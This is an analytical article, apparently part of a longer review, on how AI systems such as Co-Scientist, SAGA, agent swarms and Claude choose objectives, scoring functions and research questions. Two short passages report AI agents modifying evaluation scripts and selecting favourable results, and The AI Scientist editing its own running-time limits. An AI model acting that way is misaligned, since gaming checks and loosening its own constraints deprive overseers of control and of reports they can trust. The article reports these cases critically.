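In the leukaemia study, people made several choices before and after the search. The researchers wanted new uses for existing drugs, which limited the candidates to compounds that had already been made and usually tested for safety. The oncologists then picked five drugs to test in the laboratory, and three of them worked (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin).

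Some of the five drugs already had laboratory evidence against this cancer. Gottweis and colleagues therefore also looked for candidates without such evidence and tested three. One of them, KIRA6, inhibited the growth of several leukaemia cell lines.

Neither hit rate is much evidence of how well the ranking worked, because nobody tested a matching set of drugs that the oncologists had picked without the system or that the judge model had ranked near the bottom. The oncologists' selection may have contributed as much as the judge's. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish also fail in patients, because too little reaches the tumour or because they harm healthy cells.

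The study of liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, began when Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University asked which epigenetic changes contribute to the scarring. These are changes in how cells use their genes that leave the DNA sequence intact. The group had already chosen a direction by asking about epigenetics, since fibrosis researchers could equally have looked at inflammation or at signals between cells.

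Co-Scientist proposed three epigenetic regulators as targets. The researchers tested drugs that act on them in hepatic organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the three targets significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells, and one of these drugs was already approved in the United States for another disease. The experiment supports the targets more directly than an expert's rating could. It doesn't show that the highest-rated hypotheses were better than lower-rated ones, because the researchers did not test both.

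### A question with a known answer

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how the same pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, end up in very different species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Cf-PICIs spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but each phage usually infects a narrow range of bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium.

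Its experiments had shown that a cf-PICI builds its own shell and can attach it to the tails of many different phages. The tail determines which bacterium receives the DNA, so using different tails lets the cf-PICI reach different species. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked essentially this mechanism as its top hypothesis. The laboratory work had taken years, although much of that time went into proving the mechanism, which Co-Scientist did not do.

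Critics pointed out that Co-Scientist had strong clues, because the material it received included a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group reported that these elements take tails from phages. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from phages that infect different species. Penadés replied that the relevant facts were public only in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. His group had also tried other AI tools, which did not find the answer.

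The two positions are compatible. Combining published facts is a large part of forming a hypothesis, so the clues do not make the result trivial. But people who know an answer also know which background is relevant, and they can unintentionally leave out the false leads that occupied them for years. The test shows that Co-Scientist could complete the last step after experts had selected the relevant background. It shows less about how useful the system would be to a laboratory that does not yet know which of its earlier papers matters.

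This test of the ranking has an advantage over GPQA because the answer was unpublished, so the judge could not have recognised it from its training data. The answer still ranked first. A single question can't show how often this would happen. Other laboratories could repeat the exercise with findings they are about to publish, ideally having someone who doesn't know the result write the prompt.

Penadés has said that the system's other hypotheses also made sense, and that his laboratory began to investigate one that its members had never considered. The system had ranked that idea below the one they already knew to be right, but they pursued it because they judged it worth an experiment.

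### One strategy out of 108

In a more recent case, the system misinterpreted the goal. In July 2026, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is out of control in most cancers and that drug developers have failed to block for decades. The Argentine news site Infobae reported the case, retelling a feature by Elie Dolgin in *Nature* of 24 September.

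Before the search began, Pertl and her colleague Kalon Overholt spent almost an hour correcting how Co-Scientist had interpreted the question, which was about clusters of proteins that affect whether a gene is active. The system had treated the clusters as the drug instead of the drug's target. It had also treated all such clusters as activating genes, although some suppress them.

Overnight, the corrected system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them. The remaining strategy was to make the clusters that activate the gene stick together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Overholt said the group had never thought of anything like it. Dewpoint Therapeutics, which Pertl's supervisor Richard Young co-founded, takes the opposite approach and tries to dissolve such clusters.

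A few weeks later, Pertl repeated the request and added the time and budget of a doctoral project. This time Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

The hour spent correcting the misreading affected the outcome more than any choice among the 108 strategies could have. Without the correction, all 108 would have addressed the wrong problem, and the judge model would have ranked them by how well they solved it, giving ratings that looked normal. Pertl and Overholt caught the error because they knew enough cancer biology to see that the restated question differed from their own.

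The second run shows that a general criterion such as testability can miss a user's practical limits. Testability was among the system's default criteria, and the strategy passed. But a test that a well-funded company could run may be out of reach for one student with a few years. Once Pertl stated those limits, they ruled out everything. According to Infobae, Ross King, whose robot scientist Adam ran its own experiments, considers the protocols that AI systems write not very good and more like recipes. A judge model may accept such a protocol as proof of testability because it reads like a plan, even if a scientist who tried to follow it would find gaps.

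This case is limited evidence. Pertl seems to have run each version only once, and repeating the first request might also have produced something different. Returning nothing may have been right if no worthwhile attack on MYC fits in a doctoral project, or the judge may have applied the budget too strictly. The surviving strategy is surprising and perhaps clever, but Infobae reports no laboratory test of it, so nobody can yet say whether it is true.

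### Steering without writing the evaluator

Scientists who use Co-Scientist keep a good deal of control over the direction of research. They choose the disease and often the type of mechanism, as Peltz's group did with epigenetics. They supply the background, add their own hypotheses and set limits. A single sentence about money can change the result from one strategy to none. The scientists decide which suggestions to test in the laboratory.

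Scientists give up control over how the system compares two answers that both fit their goal. An instruction such as "prefer novel mechanisms" influences that comparison, but the judge model determines what counts as novel and how much novelty matters relative to other qualities. Google's choice of model, default criteria and debate instructions therefore affects how ideas are ranked in every field where scientists use the system. If the judge model ranks one kind of explanation too low, laboratories studying unrelated diseases may all see fewer ideas of that kind near the top of their lists.

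Scientists can read the debates more easily than a page of code, which could help them find such a bias. But the debates are a less dependable record of the scoring. In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator's formula produced the score, whereas the reasons a model states in a debate may not be the ones that decided the verdict. Swapping the order of two hypotheses, or shortening one without changing its content, would better test whether the verdict depends on the science.

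The evaluator is also harder to repair. Georgiev and colleagues could prove that their repaired triangle score no longer had its original fault. A scientist who disagrees with a judge model can rewrite its instructions and rerun the tournament, but cannot prove in the same way that the fault is gone. Laboratory results could help correct the judge, and Zitnik envisions systems that keep reviewing their hypotheses as experiments accumulate, while scientists choose which experiments to run. That feedback would be sparse, because testing five drugs in a laboratory gives only five results, while the judge may decide hundreds of debates in a night.

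## When the machine writes the scoring functions

Like Co-Scientist, the SAGA system that Du and colleagues built starts from a goal written in prose. SAGA has language models turn that goal into scoring functions that run as code, instead of passing it to a judge model, and the language models revise the functions as the search goes on.

Du and colleagues argue that scientists seldom know the right objectives in advance and have to revise them between runs, as AlphaEvolve's users did. SAGA automates most of this revision.

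### Planner, implementer, optimizer, analyzer

A user gives SAGA a goal and can add background information, initial objectives with their scoring code, and a set of starting candidates. The planner, a language model, then lists the objectives for the next round. Each objective has a description, a direction (maximize or minimize), and sometimes a weight. The implementer looks for an existing scoring function that matches each objective. If it finds none, it searches the web for methods, writes a Python function, and tests it on sample candidates. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, the planner has to revise the list.

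The optimizer runs the inner loop, using these functions to score candidates. By default, a language model proposes the candidates and the optimizer keeps the best. The analyzer then tracks how the scores have changed and writes code to look for problems that no score covers. It sends a report to the planner for the next round and can also end the run.

SAGA has three modes, which differ in where people can intervene. In co-pilot mode, scientists approve or revise both the planner's objectives and the analyzer's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and in autopilot mode they review neither. The implementer and optimizer run without human input in every mode, so a scientist can approve an objective without seeing the code that computes it.

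Du and colleagues checked the implementer by asking it to write functions for measures that people had already coded. On randomly chosen molecules, its scores for five such measures correlated strongly with those from the human-written code. This result is reassuring for common measures, but an unusual objective may have no human-written function to compare with.

In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator stays the same for a whole run, even if an assistant drafted it, whereas SAGA in autopilot mode can change its scoring functions several times before anyone looks at the results.

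### A score for metabolic stability

For the antibiotic task, scientists gave SAGA five initial objectives: high predicted activity against bacteria, novelty, low predicted toxicity to human cells, no structural patterns from known antibiotics, and similarity to compounds that suppliers sell. The optimizer multiplied the scores together, so a molecule had to score reasonably well on all of them.

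None of the five objectives measured drug-likeness, which summarizes how closely a molecule's size, flexibility and other properties resemble those of existing drugs. When Du and colleagues ran the optimizer alone with these objectives fixed, it raised predicted activity but lowered drug-likeness. For example, a change might raise a molecule's activity score from 0.20 to 0.25 but lower its drug-likeness from 0.8 to 0.6. If the other scores stay the same, the product of the five scores rises by 25%. If drug-likeness were included, the product would fall, because 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 is less than 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16.

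In one autopilot run, average predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.1051 in the first iteration, while average drug-likeness fell by 0.054 to 0.725. The analyzer reported that the most active molecules tended to be less drug-like. It also found that 80% of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, two chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. In response, SAGA added a stricter drug-likeness score and a score for metabolic stability:

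M = max(0, 1 − 0.15a − 0.12m − 0.18p − 0.10c)

Here a is the number of primary amines of a certain type, m the number of morpholine rings, p the number of phenols, and c the number of certain aldehyde and ketone groups. A molecule with one such amine, one morpholine ring and none of the other groups scores 0.73.

Du and colleagues say that experts later confirmed the score was correct, but it is still a proxy. It counts four features and doesn't measure how quickly a liver breaks the molecule down. Replacing the amine with an unstable group that the score doesn't count would raise the score to 0.88 without making the molecule last longer.

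It is also unclear how much the added scores helped. Du and colleagues report that the two scores moved autopilot's molecules towards high activity and drug-likeness, compared with the optimizer alone. But in their supplement they report that objectives added after the first iteration did not obviously improve the molecules, and these two scores seem to be among those objectives. All three modes had already adopted a standard drug-likeness score in the first iteration, which may account for much of the advantage over the fixed version.

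The researchers asked for drug-likeness in their written goal, so a chemist who turned that goal into a fixed evaluator would probably have included it. A fairer comparison would give the fixed version a drug-likeness score from the start. However, the machine-written objectives also improved the results of REINVENT4, an established program for generating molecules, which is some independent evidence in their favor.

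### Twenty-eight compounds

Du and colleagues had 28 compounds made and tested them against the bacterium *E. coli*. Some tests included polymyxin B nonapeptide, a helper compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. With the helper, four of the 28 inhibited growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre.

The most potent of the four was effective at 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the other three were effective at 128. Compound 8, one of the three weaker compounds, was the only one with minimal toxicity to both types of human cell at its effective dose. It is structurally unlike any known antibiotic, with a similarity of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.4 as novel. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point and say its potency and ability to enter bacteria need to improve.

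People had a large part in choosing these compounds. The team took the generated molecules that passed its evaluation metrics, searched for similar compounds that two suppliers could provide, and scored those compounds again. Experts then chose by hand among the ones that passed. The laboratory therefore tested compounds similar to SAGA's designs, rather than the designs themselves. One supplier's compounds were matched to designs from co-pilot runs only, and the other's to designs from all three modes.

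So the four active compounds provide little evidence of how well autopilot works on its own. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as compounds from the fixed-objective version or ones the experts picked from the same suppliers without SAGA. Four out of 28 may be a good result, but nobody can tell how much of it came from changing the objectives.

### Three binders

SAGA also designed nanobodies, which are small fragments derived from the antibodies of camels and their relatives. The target was PD-L1, a protein that many tumours use to evade the immune system. Scientists supplied a list of common measures from protein design, such as structure-prediction programs' confidence scores for the nanobody's fit with its target. The planner could add objectives and change their weights, but its instructions required it to keep eight measures throughout.

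Three of the 24 nanobodies that the team tested bound to PD-L1, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar. The dissociation constant is the concentration at which half of the target is occupied, so a lower number means tighter binding. None of the individual measures separated binders from non-binders at the usual 5% significance level, but SAGA's combined score did (p = 0.03). If the score had nothing to do with binding, a separation at least this clear would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

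Du and colleagues take this as evidence that SAGA can find better predictors of binding, but three binders are too few to establish much. The test they used depends only on where the three binders rank among the 24 nanobodies. If they ranked 1st, 4th and 8th, a two-sided test would give p = 0.03. If only the last one moved, from 8th to 12th, p would rise to 0.08 and the result would no longer be significant.

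The individual measures were also tested on only three binders, so their failure to reach significance doesn't show that they predict worse than the combined score. Comparing them directly on a new, larger set of nanobodies, with the scoring formula fixed beforehand, would be much more informative.

One of the binders has a predicted helix where nanobodies normally have a flexible loop. Du and colleagues cite this as a sign that SAGA can explore beyond conventional designs. In a co-pilot run, however, a scientist had made a helix there a strict requirement. In semi-pilot mode, scientists only pointed out that the predicted structure of this region was uncertain, and SAGA itself suggested allowing a helix.

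### Autopilot and human guidance

Autopilot often did about as well as the modes with human guidance:

| Task | Initial objectives | Autopilot compared with human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | The five listed above | Similar |
| DNA sequences that activate genes in liver cells | High predicted activity in liver cells and low activity in two other cell types | Similar specificity, with more diverse and stable sequences |
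| Superhard materials | Two measures of stiffness | Similar on all five metrics |
| Separating butanol from water | Purity of the products | Better than optimizing purity alone, but with more variable material flows than co-pilot |

Du and colleagues ran each mode three times per task, which is too few to detect small differences.

In every mode, people chose the task, the primary objectives, the metrics for the final comparison and the laboratory experiments. They also wrote the background information, which the planner and analyzer received in every iteration along with the goal. Du and colleagues call the goal and background information a "persistent scientific charter".

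The charter for the DNA task called for diverse sequences specific to liver cells, and suggested considering their stability and known motifs, which are short patterns that regulatory proteins recognize. The researchers' final metrics covered the same four properties. Autopilot still had to turn them into useful scores, but it didn't have to work out which properties to score.

The antibiotic metrics overlapped with the objectives more directly. Of the 11 metrics, those for activity, novelty, toxicity and known antibiotic patterns were essentially the same calculations SAGA had started with, although Du and colleagues describe the metrics as unseen during the run. Chemists also set the thresholds for passing.

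The search for superhard materials provides the best evidence that autopilot can identify objectives on its own. The goal mentioned only superhard materials for precision cutting tools, and the initial objectives covered stiffness. SAGA added the other three metrics used in the final comparison: hardness, thermodynamic stability and a measure of brittleness. These are standard properties in the field, and the background text included a request for common, well-defined ones. A materials scientist would probably have listed the same criteria.

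All these comparisons measure performance on metrics that people had already chosen, which isn't the same as control. Metabolic stability was not among the 11 antibiotic metrics, so a molecule that gained stability would get no credit for it. Nor would a chemist in co-pilot mode get credit for steering the search away from awkward structures that the metrics allowed. So two modes could get the same scores with very different molecules.

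Researchers could measure who controls the direction by asking chemists which candidates they would take to the laboratory, without telling them which mode produced each one. Researchers could also remove the background text and see how far the planner's objectives move from the scientists'.

In one case, SAGA did change the meaning of a goal. The task was to design permanent magnets with low supply-chain risk, which the researchers had measured by how much a few countries dominate each element's supply. In semi-pilot mode, SAGA introduced a different index that directly penalizes rare-earth elements. Du and colleagues think it may be better than the original. But a magnet without rare earths could still depend on an element that comes mostly from one country, so the choice of index affects which materials look safe.

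### Forty-two objectives for one problem

SAGA usually combines a small set of current objectives. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, describe a system that keeps every objective and decides by a vote among them. They used it to improve a program for 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that at least one condition holds in every clause. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false".

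A solver that is fast with 100 variables may be impractical with 1,000, but testing every solver on large problems would take too much computation. The search therefore needs a proxy that predicts performance on large problems from less demanding tests.

One model agent plans the research and another writes the solvers. An Objective Agent writes scoring functions that turn test results into a number, and a meta-agent reviews them. None of these agents can change the evaluation schedule, which fixes the problem sizes and the number of steps allowed. Each size has 100 test problems, and a solver clears that size if it solves more than half of them within the step limit. The search produced 414 solvers and 42 scoring functions. A person had written one of the scoring functions.

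Every scoring function ranks all the solvers. The system measures how well two functions agree with Kendall's τ, which is the share of solver pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A function's weight, before scaling so that all the weights add up to one, is

w = max(median τ, 0) × 0.9ᵏ.

The median is that of the function's τ values, which measure its agreement with each of the others, and k is the number of rounds since the function was created. If a function's τ values are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, the median is 0.6. After five rounds its weight is 0.6 × 0.59, or about 0.35. A function that mostly disagrees with the rest gets no weight. The meta-agent can then raise or lower each weight, and a solver's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

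The top solver needed a median of about 655,000 steps on new problems with 2,560 variables. The tuned original program solved fewer than half of them within 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times higher. But both these problems and those used in the search were "planted", meaning that researchers built them around a known solution. On 640-variable random problems without a planted solution, the new solver needed about 124,000 steps and the tuned original needed 71,000. The evaluation schedule had directed the search towards one family of problems, and the new scoring functions could not correct that.

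The voting system did help with a fault in the human-written function, which extrapolated from small problems to predict how many steps a solver would need for 2,000 variables. The function ranked one solver second because its results fitted a smooth curve almost perfectly, even though nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. The combined ranking from the voting system put that solver 172nd.

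Even so, the same human-written function led to the fastest solver when Zhang and colleagues used it alone. They compared several set-ups by the largest problem size that any solver cleared, starting from 453 variables:

| Scoring | After 56 new solvers | After 166 new solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the meta-agent | 905 | 1,280 |
| Voting, without the meta-agent | 905 | 905 |
| Human-written function, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
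| Human-written function, second run | 640 | 640 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that voting gives a stable ranking and reduces the risk of relying on one flawed proxy. The comparison supports the second point better than any claim that voting finds better solvers, because the two runs with the human-written function differ so much that single runs of the other set-ups can't show which is best. The researchers also chose to measure success by the largest size cleared, so people again defined success for the machine-written objectives.

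### Who judges the new objectives?

When a machine writes a scoring function, something has to check whether the function is any good. If another scoring function does this, it needs checking too. This could go on without end, so in practice every system has to stop checking at some point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the objective itself only moves the problem "up one level".

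Their own system relies partly on agreement between the functions, which is weak evidence if the functions share a mistake. A group of 23 similar functions held 74% of the total weight, and 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments. The same model had written nearly all the functions, so their agreement could reflect its habits. The meta-agent provides another check by comparing the functions with a human-written goal of good performance on large problems. That goal still guided its final review, after the last solver, when it gave the researchers' own function no weight.

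The fixed schedule is a firmer stopping point, because the Objective Agent can reinterpret the test results but can't change the tests. Zhang and colleagues added this restriction because agents in early experiments with fewer limits modified the evaluation scripts and selected favourable results.

In SAGA's autopilot mode, people write only the charter. GPT-5 interprets it and writes both the planner's objectives and the analyzer's final report, so a misreading could produce both a bad objective and a favorable report on it. Laboratory tests can expose the mistake only after the run. Du and colleagues say SAGA would need an extension to use feedback from experts or experiments where computation can't verify the results.

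*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real evaluations as the final check, which may be experiments or detailed simulations that take hours or days. Its system has language models write quick proxy evaluators, adjusts them to fit the real results so far, and keeps those that best identify the top candidates. The proxies decide which candidates to test next, so a bad proxy can waste a test, but a candidate must pass a real evaluation before it can become a parent for new candidates or the current best.

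The researchers illustrate the danger of a fixed proxy with designs for a fluorescent protein. As the search moved away from the proxy's training data, predicted fluorescence rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Across five design tasks, *Janus* needed 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average to reach 99% of the improvement that a similar system achieved without evolving proxies. People still define the real evaluation, but the proxies also influence the direction of the search, since a good candidate may never be tested if they all give it a low score.

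*AgentDiscover* (2026) avoids the regress by keeping the evaluator fixed and giving a coding agent control over the search procedure. The agent decides which earlier attempts to revisit, which experiments to run and which directions to abandon. It can therefore change which kinds of answer the search explores without writing any scoring functions.

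## When the machine chooses the question

With AgentDiscover, people still supply the problem and the evaluator. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their swarms of agents an area of research but no problem or evaluator, and the agents chose which problems in that area to work on.

### An area of research and no problem

The narrowest area was a single topic in quantum interior-point methods, which are algorithms for solving optimization problems on a quantum computer. The widest was all of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimization problems with curved relationships and some variables that must be whole numbers. Other runs covered molecular thermodynamics, transport theory, aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together) and catalysis on solid surfaces. The two researchers ruled out some subjects, and in several runs they gave the agents a named researcher's interests as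 a guide to relevance.

The agents usually built their own collection of papers before starting. Gusev and Bernal Neira asked them for substantial, original and correct contributions, and to put importance and usefulness ahead of the number of results. They also told the agents not to stop when they had something publishable. Every result had to pass a review by a fresh agent with no memory of the work. Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, through subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. The researchers estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

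No program ranked the results, but the reviewing agents did some of an evaluator's work, much like Co-Scientist's judge models. Co-Scientist's hypotheses all answer the scientist's question, whereas the swarm's reviewers judged answers to questions that other agents had picked. A reviewer could reject a faulty proof, but a sound proof of a dull theorem would pass unless the reviewer could also judge which problems were worth solving.

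The agents also recommended which results deserved a full paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira made the final choice, based partly on those recommendations and partly on how much of their subscription allowance remained. By their rough estimate, writing a paper used more computation than obtaining its results, so each paper they requested left less for new research.

### Where the questions came from

By 25 September 2026 the agents had material for 45 papers and eight programmes of laboratory experiments, and had finished drafts of 22 of the papers. Thirty-seven of the 45 papers were in the two optimization areas, the researchers' own field. Each swarm had to stay in its area and the researchers decided when to stop a run, so this count doesn't show that the agents preferred optimization.

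Many of the questions came from published papers. In mixed-integer nonlinear programming, the agents claim to have disproved two published conjectures and settled three others about combining quadratic inequalities. They also sharpened known results. In one thermodynamics draft, they studied how large a heat reservoir must be before a system in contact with it behaves as though the reservoir were infinite. Earlier work had shown that for a system of size N, a reservoir of order N² is enough. The agents claim that for the systems they studied, the true scale is N^(3/2) at the point where two phases coexist. Ignoring constants, that lowers the requirement from 100 million to one million when N is 10,000.

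Gusev and Bernal Neira say that the agents took both their problems and their techniques from the papers they had collected. The agents therefore could not work on an open problem stated only in a paper they could not reach. The collection limited the search much as FunSearch's skeleton did, although the agents did most of the collecting. Another system from 2026 drew on the literature more systematically, extracting about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers.

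In the work on quantum interior-point methods, the agents concluded that the main obstacle in the hard cases they studied was often loading data into the quantum computer and reading answers out, rather than the linear algebra in between. If they are right, this affects whether such methods are worth developing. The agents raised that question themselves, and it is larger than the ones most of the drafts address.

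### How the researchers judged the runs

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe most of the output as solid research of ordinary importance. They say that they base this judgment on their own reading, not on any measurement, and that they have reviewed only part of the material. They found no major scientific error in that part. They are better placed to judge the optimization papers than the physical science papers, for which they chose areas that colleagues in their department work on.

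The best-documented failure involved a checker that the agents built. For a problem that asks for the lowest possible value, a lower bound is a number that provably no solution can go below. The agents wrote a program that produced such bounds, with certificates that a separate program could verify, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 standard test problems.

Another agent later audited the checker and found that it accepted steps it should have rejected. It had not enforced some of the conditions the proofs relied on, and some arithmetic that should have been exact was off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The agents repaired the checker and withdrew the claim. Only 188 of the original certificates passed the corrected check. The other 81, or 30% of the total, had not justified their bounds. A new run then certified 203 of the 289. None of the original bounds turned out to be false.

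The agents had therefore chosen a goal, written the evaluator for it, reported an inflated score and found the mistake, all before a person looked. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that agents caught every known error, but there was no separate human review of the same material, so the number of errors the agents missed is unknown.

The researchers also argue that their involvement had limited the agents. Earlier in 2026 they had built several tools in which a person directed the research and checked each result, without success. Without supervision, the agents produced results within a day. But the models had also improved in the meantime. The oldest model in the swarm runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, became public only in July. A fair test would use the same model on the same topic with and without a person directing it.

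### A partial result on the Riemann hypothesis

The model may have to choose a question even when a person names a specific problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its staff members, who had no training in mathematics, had told an unreleased version of Claude to work in earnest on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude made all the mathematical decisions itself. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and nobody has yet proved it.

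Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude proved only a narrower result, that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified a version of the proof.

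The staff member could not have specified that target, because choosing it required knowing which partial results mathematicians value and which might be within reach. But number theorists had been raising this percentage for decades, so the target Claude chose already had a measure of progress. Anyone could see that 66% was better than 42%, even though nobody had written an evaluator for the run.

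### Interesting reverse transcriptases

No comparable number existed for the enzyme search that Anthropic announced on 23 September. The company had formed a biology research group that spring and built a laboratory for it. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

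The scientists chose a large database of DNA sequences and a family of enzymes called reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, they asked Claude to find interesting examples. About 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The agents identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20.

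The agents therefore discarded about 9,999 of every 10,000 enzymes. The whole budget averages roughly 1,000 tokens per enzyme, less than two pages of text, so the agents cannot have considered most of them at length. Spent only on the 3,500 candidates, the same budget would allow 60,000 tokens each, enough for a much closer look. Whatever rule the agents used for the first cut had a large effect on what they could find later.

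One agent noticed a long series of regularly spaced repeats in the DNA next to a reverse transcriptase gene. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, the repeats stood out because they resembled those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Claude counted the repeats, measured their spacing, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's scientists then studied the repeats in the laboratory, where people do all the experiments, and found that the cell copies them into a set of short RNAs.

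Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and says nobody yet knows what it does. Biologists had already identified the enzyme. The claimed discovery is that the enzyme, the repeats and a neighbouring protein form a system. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed Anthropic's preprint and called the link between the repeats and the enzyme "genuinely intriguing", but said it needed more investigation.

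Claude seems to have treated systems as interesting if they looked like CRISPR. That is a reasonable criterion, since researchers first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA and it later proved very useful. But it favours systems that resemble earlier successes. A system that worked in an entirely new way might have no familiar features in its DNA, and could easily have been among the 200,000 that the agents dropped.

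A known enzyme in an unexpected setting may still be worth studying. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an analysis of almost 18 million papers, which found that the most cited ones combine conventional knowledge with an unusual pairing of earlier work. ART fits that description well. Anthropic could test Claude's judgment more directly by mixing the 20 finalists with 20 systems drawn at random from the other 3,480, and asking biologists who don't know which are which to pick the ones they would study.

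### The Copenhagen group's claim

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude. The New York Times reported his claim, and the Irish Times reprinted the report as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

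Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He also says his group analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. He had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which summarises the New York Times report in Russian, quotes him as worrying that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. He is winding down his projects with Claude.

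Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Both accounts could be true. Mestre's group may have understood the system first without publishing it, and Claude may have found it again from public data. The group would then have a strong claim to have discovered it first, and Anthropic could still claim that Claude worked independently. If two searches reached the same system, that would also be mild evidence that it stands out to specialists and that Claude judged well what was interesting.

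If Mestre's drafts did influence Claude, then a person had already done the hard part of the choice by picking one enzyme system out of thousands as worth years of work, even though the instruction was open. The announcement and the novelty of the result are not enough for outsiders to determine whether the drafts had this influence. They would need to examine the training data and the agents' logs, ideally through someone both sides trust.

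### A chemical reaction chosen in three days

On 2 October 2026, Google and Molecule.one, a Polish company with an automated laboratory, began an open-ended chemistry project that combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's software for planning and running experiments. The researchers wanted to see whether the system could come up with a research idea of scientific or commercial value, and they treated it rather like a graduate student with a supervisor. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, their guidance included looking for valuable new reagents that could enable a new kind of reaction. They also asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same container, to keep costs down.

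Within three days the system had produced an idea and a detailed plan. It proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join through a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain such structures. On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted.

The first round mostly failed. The robots made some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen stayed in place. The chemists analysed the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the system had predicted. One of the 384 experiments did not contain both ingredients, and it worked.

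The chemists confirmed some of the results by hand and asked the system to plan a second round without the troublesome ingredient. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, as did six of seven one-pot reactions in the last round. These rates are not directly comparable because the rounds had different conditions and aims, but the change after the chemists' diagnosis was large.

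After 31 days the project had produced 52 compounds, and 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, according to Inc. Russia. Chemists can't order those 39 from these catalogues, but someone may already have made them, and it's possible that nobody needs them. There are better reasons to think the method might be useful: it works with a wide range of starting materials, and its reagent costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. Nobody has tested the method in industry.

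Google and Molecule.one's paper calls the precise editing of a molecule's skeleton a "holy grail" of organic chemistry, and its authors take the system's choice of a common drug structure as a sign that it understood what chemists care about. But this also means the system chose a goal that chemists already valued. Stan Jastrzębski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, expects that AI systems running tens of thousands of such cycles might eventually produce science unlike anything people would think of. One cycle aimed at a well-known goal is little evidence for or against that prediction.

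Molecule.one had reported a similar project with OpenAI in June. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* quotes the company's head, Piotr Byrski, on who did what. Molecule.one's scientists wrote the prompts and approved the experiments. GPT-5.4 chose the topic, an unreliable reaction used in making drugs, and suggested that a mild oxidant would improve it. Over 10,080 reactions in two rounds, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. People then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, and 11 gave higher yields.

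That topic already had a usable score, because chemists can measure the yield of an existing reaction before and after a change. The October system chose a reaction that did not yet work, so its first round showed the chemists only that something was wrong. They had to examine the products to find out what, and at that point a chemist's diagnosis was more useful than a score.

### Three workshop papers

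Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, also developed The AI Scientist, which chooses questions in machine learning, where it can run the experiments itself. The system proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and has a model review it. *Nature* published a paper on the system in March 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the 2024 version needed a human-written template for each experiment, while the 2025 version did not. The system's developers saw it edit the limits they had placed on its running time, which shows why an open-ended agent should not control its own constraints.

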